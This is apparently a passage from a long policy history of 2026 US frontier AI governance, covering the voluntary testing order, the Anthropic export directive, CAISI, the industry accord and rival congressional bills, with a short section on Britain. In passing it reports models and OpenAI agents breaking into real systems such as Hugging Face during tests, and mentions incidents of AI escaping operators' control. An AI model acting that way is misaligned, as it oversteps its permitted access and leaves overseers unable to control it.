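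Other people in the administration worried that any review would slow American companies. In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying whether future AIs should go through a process "just like an FDA drug", meaning approval before sale. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and David Sacks, who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI until March, quickly played this down. Hassett then said nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". Sacks argued that American developers were not the real problem, because Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months. He wanted the government to use that time to strengthen its computer systems.

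Sacks was right that reviewing American models would not stop a Chinese one. But testing the American models would show defenders which attacks to expect, which would be useful during the six months he described.

In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) argues more broadly against controlling development. He says that inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but that a data centre training a dangerous model looks like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. In his view, a country that restrained itself would fall behind rivals that only pretended to. He also doubts that formal safety tests before release would work, because the risks are so varied and the technology changes so fast. His argument is a serious objection to any treaty that depends on inspecting foreign laboratories, but a weaker one to testing at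 home, where the government knows which companies train the largest models and can ask them for access. Koonin accepts that domestic oversight can produce transparency and accountability. His claim that a credit card and a cloud account are enough to build a dangerous system may be true of smaller models, but not of frontier ones, which need enormous amounts of computing.

### The order of 2 June

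Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled at the last minute, saying he worried that it "could dull America's edge". According to press reports, Sacks persuaded him to wait. Trump signed a version on 2 June.

Accounts differ on what changed between the May draft and the final order. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the two texts and identifies two notable differences. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while the final order allowed 30; some industry officials had wanted 14. The final order also added the Commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies had to consult. Bessent told the Senate that only the deadline for a new clearinghouse had changed, from 90 days to 30. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, replied that the draft he had seen was "stronger than strictly voluntary",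 according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). The Next Web reported that a draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate, which seems inconsistent with the draft BGR examined, since that draft did not require anyone to consult the Commerce secretary. Officials may have circulated several drafts. BGR's account deserves the most weight because it rests on a comparison of texts. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) also found the signed order nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May.

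The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divided the work as follows. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security.

| Agency | Its own task | Shared work on model testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treasury | Form a clearinghouse in which government and industry find and patch software flaws | Joint lead |
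| NSA | Decide which models count as "covered frontier models" | Joint lead |
| CISA | Issue binding instructions on the security of civilian government systems | Joint lead |
| Commerce, through NIST | None | Consulted |

The order does not mention CAISI. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, calling CAISI's absence "hard to ignore".

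A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether its model is covered. The head of the NSA consults other officials and decides based on classified tests of the model's hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. Axios describes the 30 days as running up to public release, but the public may get the model later than the partners do. Because the tests are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will be covered. The tests measure only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

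None of this binds a developer. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If the 30 days run out while the NSA is still testing, the developer can apparently go ahead.

The Treasury's leading role surprised some specialists. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, told a House committee that the biggest threats from AI came from people seeking financial gain, and that he was comfortable with Bessent in charge. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the administration, suggests that CISA's weakness was another reason. The agency had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials since Trump took office, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by a further $700 million. The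 Treasury knew the dangers to banks but had little experience of testing AI.

The three lead agencies had until 1 August to design the tests and the voluntary framework. In August, Gold's unnamed sources at AI companies were still unsure which models the government would review, and a White House official said only that work on implementing the framework was continuing.

### Export controls on Anthropic

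On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, Commerce used a compulsory power. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which had proposed the reporting rule in 2024, directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted after another company warned it that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Gold's account places the directive before the June order, but the Brennan Center was writing four days after the directive.

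US export law covers technology as well as goods, and giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. Anthropic responded to the directive about foreigners by taking both models offline for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

The directive did not contradict the June order. The order's ban on mandatory licensing applied only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserved "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". Commerce had almost no role under the order, but it had a statute it could use against a developer, while the three lead agencies had nothing comparable.

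The bureau could also skip most of the steps that had let opponents challenge the CFTC, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from public comment and the ordinary route to court review. But export law is a poor substitute for a safety law. Commerce could use it to restrict who used a model, and could not use it to make a developer test the model or meet a safety standard. Export law is also designed to control foreign access, though the danger may come from Americans.

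Anthropic called the government's actions overblown and not grounded in technical facts. In the same period, Gold reports, the White House wanted OpenAI to limit its strongest model to government-approved partners, and OpenAI objected that this was not sustainable. The administration's defenders told CNN that officials needed flexibility because fixed rules for a fast-changing technology could soon be out of date. This argument had some merit, since a weakness in a powerful hacking model may need a response within hours.

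Flexibility also made it hard to tell why the government had acted. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that designation unconstitutional. Some people wondered whether the same dispute had led to the export directive. Allies of the administration denied it, but the government had described its security concerns too vaguely for outsiders to judge.

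On 26 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the administration, and Mueller reported that the talks could delay the voluntary framework. By August, according to Gold, the two sides had resolved the matter and the models were widely available.

### What happened to CAISI

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had restricted CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House's National Cyber Director and head of science policy on 26 June about reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and supported the effort to protect critical systems, but asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. He argued that open results help American researchers, and gave CAISI's work on DeepSeek as an example. The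 letter was harder to dismiss as a partisan attack because Budd belonged to the president's party, but the White House did not have to comply with it.

CAISI was also very small. Gold estimated that it had about 30 staff and less than $15 million in annual funding, and that its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, had three times as many staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, although most of the leading developers are American. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST also became CAISI's acting director.

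In the autumn CAISI was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order placed no duties on private companies, though in it Trump asked White House officials to draft a new legal definition for Congress to consider.

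Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials might alter or bury findings that embarrassed the industry or the president. Others thought the arrangement might bring the staff's own office more influence and money. Both could happen, since the president's attention helps an office get things done as long as its findings suit him.

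The Associated Press also reported that the office had stopped publishing its research. That seems to have been true of its tests of particular models, but on 16 October the office published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI systems escape their operators' control, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The NSA and CISA co-authored the practices, so the rival agencies were at least able to work together by then.

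Each of these changes happened without a vote in Congress, because no statute fixed the office's name, duties or place in government. In June, the House Science Committee approved a bill that would put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The administration responded by asking the companies to police themselves. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

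Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of checks. A company monitors its models during training and use, with particular attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works, an outside auditor examines the company, and a board committee reviews its compliance. The accord covers more dangers than the June order, which dealt only with hacking, but it is voluntary and the company hires the auditor. Arnold & Porter suggests that such promises can still matter in law because they may shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that did not sign.

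On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chaired the SEC in Trump's first term. The three vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office. None of the four leading posts went to Commerce, which had the testing staff, or to the Treasury, which had led on the June order.

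The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It asked the president's science advisers, whom Sacks was co-chairing in May, for a report on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of the models. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported and Stan (2026) cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

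The leaders nevertheless warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated". Emil Michael, the vice chair from the Defense Department, is to build a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and failures of their safeguards. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter also includes the question of whether the law should require such reports. Biden's order had required developers to report on their training and safety tests rather than on accidents, but both ideas are based on the premise that the government needs information companies may not volunteer.

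The Force has no statutory authority to punish a company that ignores it. Companies still had reason to listen, because the government had shown it could use export controls and military contracts against a developer. Such pressure can make companies cooperate, but without a published rule they cannot easily tell in advance what will satisfy the government. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

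Other parts of the government continued to organise separately. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI cases and deal with the Super Intelligence Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

On 3 December administration officials met representatives of the six companies and set the accord's first dates. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls were to be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies made these promises to the president, and missing the dates would not break any law.

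## 2023–2026: why Congress has not yet created a frontier AI regulator

Only Congress could turn the companies' voluntary promises of 2026 into legal duties. Since 2023 its members have proposed putting frontier AI under the Energy Department, the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security or a new agency, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these plans. The hardest dispute was over whether a federal law should override existing state laws. The limits of each committee's jurisdiction and the congressional calendar caused further delay.

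### Licences and a missed deadline

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and withdraw the licence of any developer that broke its safety rules. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed an independent licensing body that September, but did not turn their outline into a full bill before that Congress ended.

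Critics feared that licensing would protect large developers from competitors that could not afford the process. There was also no agreed test of whether a model was safe enough to license. IBM's witness at the May 2023 hearing wanted existing regulators to deal with particular uses of AI instead. Altman later turned against licensing, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

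Senators also found it hard to decide where to put a regulator. In April 2024 a group led by the Republican Mitt Romney listed four options: a new agency, Commerce, Energy, or a body to coordinate existing agencies. They chose Commerce, but did not introduce their bill until December, about two weeks before the Congress ended.

A more modest plan failed at the same time. Two bills would have given the government's testing office, then called the AI Safety Institute, a basis in statute but no power to compel developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, worked on the House version, which was about "voluntary best practices and technical standards", according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*. Committees in both chambers approved their versions by September 2024, and more than 60 companies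 and other organisations asked Congress to finish the legislation by the end of the year. Congress did not, and both bills expired in January 2025.

The calendar was one reason, but Republicans also had little incentive to make part of Biden's AI policy permanent. They had just won the White House and the Senate, and had promised to repeal his AI order. The office therefore had no statute to protect it when the Trump administration renamed it and restricted its work.

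### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority. Senate rules restrict such bills to matters that affect federal money, so Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to broadband grants. A later compromise cut the moratorium to five years.

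On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Many senators were worried about overriding state laws on child safety and copyright, according to *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted with the majority once they had lost. Procedure also mattered, because senators could vote on the AI moratorium separately, whereas the 1998 moratorium on the CFTC was part of a must-pass spending bill.

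The 1998 moratorium stopped a federal agency from acting while other federal officials studied the market, whereas the moratorium proposed in 2025 would have stopped the states even though no federal agency had the power to act in their place.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass the moratorium on state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, called the provision "a poison pill", and Democrats had enough votes to block the bill because it needed 60 in the Senate. The leaders left the moratorium out. Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025) quotes Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as saying that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing". He was willing to override state laws if Congress first set a reasonable standard.

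On 11 December 2025, President Trump acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes objections from both parties, including from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who argued that "an executive order can't block states". He was right that the order itself displaced no state law. To block a state law, the administration needed a court to find that it conflicted with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress had passed no AI statute that could provide grounds for such a ruling.

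By May 2026 the task force existed, but Commerce's list and some of the other steps had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law could displace state laws like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission had no power to do this.

Pressure on the states worked better than the legal theory. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent, but the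 White House wrote to a state Senate leader that it considered the bill "unfixable", and the bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary that June with 69.5% of the vote, so the White House's opposition to his bill evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters against him.

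On 20 March 2026, the White House released a four-page framework asking Congress for a national standard that would override state laws imposing "undue burdens", but leave states their general laws and their powers to protect children. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, reports that the framework explicitly opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI. Existing agencies would regulate AI in their own fields, and industry would lead on standards. This would leave a gap in the regulation of frontier models, which people use in every field. A bank regulator can set rules for a bank's chatbot, but has no authority over how a developer trains the model behind it.

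House Republicans hoped to attach the override to children's online safety bills, which had support in both parties. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* described this as their third attempt to put it into unrelated legislation.

### Five plans compared

Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with a bill that gave the job to the Energy Department, which runs national laboratories with supercomputers and nuclear weapons experts. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic then shared its own draft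 bill with members of Congress.

| Plan | Agency | Firms covered | Power to stop a model | Consultation before stopping it | Effect on state law | Sunset clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers may not release a model unless they take part in federal testing | None; the ban is automatic | None reported | Seven years |
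| Great American AI Act draft | Commerce, through CAISI | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue; most duties start at $500 million a year | No emergency order reported; courts could act against violations | Not applicable | Blocks laws specifically on developing models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Commerce, through a new under secretary | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties for bigger firms | The secretary may suspend development, release or internal use | Commerce's own under secretary | Blocks new duties on developers in three areas | None |
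| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if offered to others, earned at least $500 million the year before | The department may order a slowdown or shutdown | Commerce and intelligence officials | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce | Developers of very large models with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Commerce must ask a federal judge | None reported; the judge decides | Overrides some laws in the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act | None reported |

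Obernolte and Trahan borrowed much of their June draft from state laws in California, New York and Illinois, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows in a detailed comparison. The draft would require large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire government-licensed auditors. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would also write CAISI into law and give it $300 million over three years. CAISI's annual budget at the time was less than $15 million.

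The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) kept the audits and reports and added an emergency power. The commerce secretary could stop a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk would have to come from the model helping with a weapon, committing certain harmful acts without real human oversight, or escaping control.

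Suppose the secretary decides that a model is about to help attackers shut down several hospitals. He can issue a provisional order immediately, without notifying the developer first if the danger is too close. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If the developer waits until the tenth day, the decision could come as late as day 40, leaving the secretary only five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires on day 45. A final order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it if he makes a new finding.

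The developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until the secretary issued a final one, unless it claimed a constitutional violation. It could therefore lose 45 days of business without a judge considering the evidence. If the secretary let the provisional order expire, a court might never review it. Anthropic's draft would instead require Commerce to get an order from a federal judge in Washington before halting a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic had a business reason to prefer this, because Commerce had cut off foreign access to two of its models in June without going to court first.

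Both plans would also prevent other agencies from doing the same job. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still be able to use export controls for a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign government. The under secretary could raise the law's thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

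Lieu argued that his bill would give the government a clear procedure. MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* reports that he complained Commerce had "awkwardly" used an export law against Anthropic. But his bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applied to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing, while OpenAI's agents had used an unreleased model in an internal test.

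Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, had broader objections. He told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the government probably could not use the power quickly enough during a cyberattack, and that companies might meet the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer. The first objection is a good reason to doubt that an official in Washington could stop an attack in progress. But the bill would also make companies keep the ability to shut down their own systems, and the objection is a weaker argument against that.

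### Preemption: a bargain that satisfied neither side

In June, Obernolte and Trahan had proposed a compromise. Developers would get relief from state laws on how they build models, and safety advocates would get binding federal duties. Both provisions would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Two industry associations supported the draft, while Public Citizen, the labour federation AFL-CIO and others attacked the preemption clause, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Democrats had set up that commission in December 2025, after the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, refused to revive a bipartisan task force that Obernolte and Lieu had led. Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers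 from 42 states who warned in a letter that companies would use the clause to challenge a wide range of state laws in court.

That warning had some basis. The draft preserved state laws on how people use AI, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that many laws cover both development and use. For example, a state might require a chatbot to refuse certain requests from children, and the company might have to retrain the model to comply. A court would then have to decide whether the law regulated the chatbot's use or its development.

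The FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause to block only state laws that imposed new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but it removed the three-year limit. It explicitly protected laws on children's safety. Lieu still objected because he wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed.

The problem for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill was that it came close to requiring a federal licence, which the White House opposed, and went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's chair, Cruz, had just spent months trying to reduce AI regulation. Preemption does not explain the bill's fate, because the bill had no known provision on state law.

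### Committees and the choice of agency

The political scientist David King explains in *Turf Wars* (1997) how committees gain control of new subjects. The rules of each chamber cannot anticipate every new technology, so an official called the parliamentarian sends a bill on a new subject to the committee that has handled the most similar bills. That decision becomes a precedent for later ones. Members who want control of a subject hold hearings on it and word their bills to reach the right committee.

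King's account fits the AI bills well. Two committees were handling bills that created a similar power to stop a dangerous model. Lieu and Moran gave this power to the Department of Homeland Security, and their bill went to the Homeland Security Committee. Obernolte and Trahan gave it to the Commerce Department, and their bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which they both sit. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records a second referral to the Science Committee for the parts within its jurisdiction.

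Broad bills had more trouble because they fell under many committees. The Great American AI Act covered research, cybersecurity, schools and jobs as well as frontier models, and might have gone to as many as eight committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes how most of it was split into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee that handled its subject. The Science Committee approved the bills it received that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said. In April, he and Lieu had also combined more than 20 earlier proposals into the American Leadership in AI Act, but no committee had voted on it by late November.

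Committee rivalry probably slowed the FRONTIER Act less than the dispute over preemption did. In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, supported requiring a kill switch and hoped Congress could pass legislation after the election, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. He opposed a pause in development because he expected China to keep developing AI.

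### One national rule, or fifty

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) quotes Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that a "patchwork" of state laws could disrupt innovation. A company usually offers the same model everywhere, so a strict state can in practice decide what people in other states may use. Conflicting rules are worse. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

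CCIA's economist estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA's analysis also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Those figures cover many uses of AI, so they greatly overstate how many rules on catastrophic risks a frontier developer faces.

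The main frontier laws, in California, New York and Illinois, are fairly similar. All three require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California generally allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so a company can satisfy all three by reporting within 72 hours. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiations over the Illinois law. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the states' approach "reverse federalism", because matching state laws could create a national standard before Congress did, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

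This similarity weakens the complaint about a patchwork, at least for frontier models. Schruers also worried about the cost to small businesses, but these laws put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The patchwork complaint would be stronger if many more states passed such laws with different definitions or audit rules.

The first argument for state action is that no federal law exists to replace state laws. New York created an oversight office for frontier AI in its Department of Financial Services while Congress was still debating which federal agency to choose. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) argues that states can identify new problems and test solutions when Washington does not act. Butler directs EPIC, which opposes broad preemption. States can also respond faster than Congress as models change,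 which matters if "three years is a lifetime in AI," as Fiefia told the panel that Keith covered.

But states are poorly placed to handle some of the most serious risks. They cannot easily test a model against classified information about foreign hackers, and an attack that begins in one state can do damage in another. Even Fiefia thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His position allows a compromise in which Congress sets strong minimum rules for frontier models and states continue to regulate fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. Industry would still have reason to object if every state could add its own stricter rules for developers.

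### The election and the weeks after it

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so some of those voters may have been thinking mainly about electricity bills or a data centre near their homes.

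The result changed the bargain over preemption. In the old Congress, Democrats needed Republican support to get any federal safety rules through the House, and they had to accept preemption in return. From January they could pass a stronger bill in the House on their own. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. It would also establish an Office of AI Security in Commerce and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might continue without him. By the end of the month she had not released the full text.

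Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, still wanted his own bill to pass during the lame-duck session. He told Bloomberg Government that a kill switch was "a common sense idea". Obernolte had said in September that he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined package. In early December neither bill had received a House floor vote, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had not become law. Anthropic's text was still a private draft, and the Great American AI Act existed only as the separate bills made from it. All the bills will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

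The lame-duck session did offer a must-pass defence bill, but lawmakers were focused on using it to restrict exports of AI chips, an effort that had gained support in November. Congress was therefore more likely to restrict who could buy the chips than to create a regulator for the models.

The new majority also inherited disputes over which committees should control AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, which could have examined the subject without dividing it among existing committees. According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor then reported that some of the Democrats due to chair committees opposed such a panel and were lobbying to keep AI within their own committees. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who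 has not taken a public position on the idea.

Semafor's report is the clearest evidence for King's theory in the AI debate, though it is second-hand and does not name the lobbyists. Frank Pallone is in line to chair Energy and Commerce (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Lofgren is expected to lead the Science Committee and told FedScoop that AI would be one of her three legislative priorities (*House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*). Neither has been publicly identified as one of the lobbyists. House Democrats can settle the matter in January, when they adopt rules for the new Congress, because those rules can create select committees (National Law Review, *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*).

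A select panel might not bring agreement, because Democrats want very different things. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Pramila Jayapal would make AI companies obtain federal charters and renew them every ten years, with congressional approval for those worth at least $1 billion. Senator Mark Warner would build a testing process around NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. Some Republicans also want stronger safeguards. Moran is one of three leaders of a new House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members from both parties.

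Trump remains the largest obstacle. He has encouraged companies to police themselves and resisted measures he thinks could hold back the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* says he could veto major legislation. With 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

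## 2023–2026: Britain and the European Union

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any bill it wants, with no presidential veto or 60-vote Senate threshold to overcome. Yet Britain had no frontier AI law in December 2026. The European Union did, although its laws need the approval of both the European Parliament and most of the 27 national governments.

### Britain relies on existing regulators

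In a March 2023 white paper, Britain's Conservative government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, to AI in their own fields. The White House proposed a similar approach for American agencies in 2026. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the British government proposed neither an AI statute nor an AI regulator because it wanted to stay flexible and encourage innovation. The commentary is by lawyers who had asked in 2023 whether some issues would fall outside every regulator's remit.

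Frontier models were one such issue, since no regulator had the job of deciding whether a general-purpose model was safe to release. In November 2023 the government set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test these models. It has more than 100 technical specialists and is far better funded than CAISI, but it has no statutory powers either. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident. A company can also release a model that the institute considers more dangerous than the company does.

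The institute depends on Washington's goodwill as well as the developers'. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October 2026 that the government had spent weeks in talks with developers and the US government to keep the institute's access to the most powerful models before release (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The talks succeeded, and the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the US export directive against Anthropic in June had covered all foreign nationals, including British testers if read literally. A British statute could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if Washington forbade that access, the company could comply with both governments only by keeping the model out of Britain.

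### A promise without a bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The party won a large majority that July. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for a session of Parliament, repeated the aim but listed no AI bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would come within a year and turn the developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties.

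Ministers then postponed the bill twice. In February 2025, press reports citing unnamed sources said that ministers wanted to stay in line with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June Kyle gave a different reason. He now wanted a broader bill, in a later session, that would also cover copyright. The House of Lords had repeatedly defeated the government that spring over AI companies' use of copyrighted work. The safety bill would now have to wait until AI developers and the music, film and publishing industries settled their copyright dispute, which had little to do with dangerous models. The American crypto bill similarly failed over an ethics clause.

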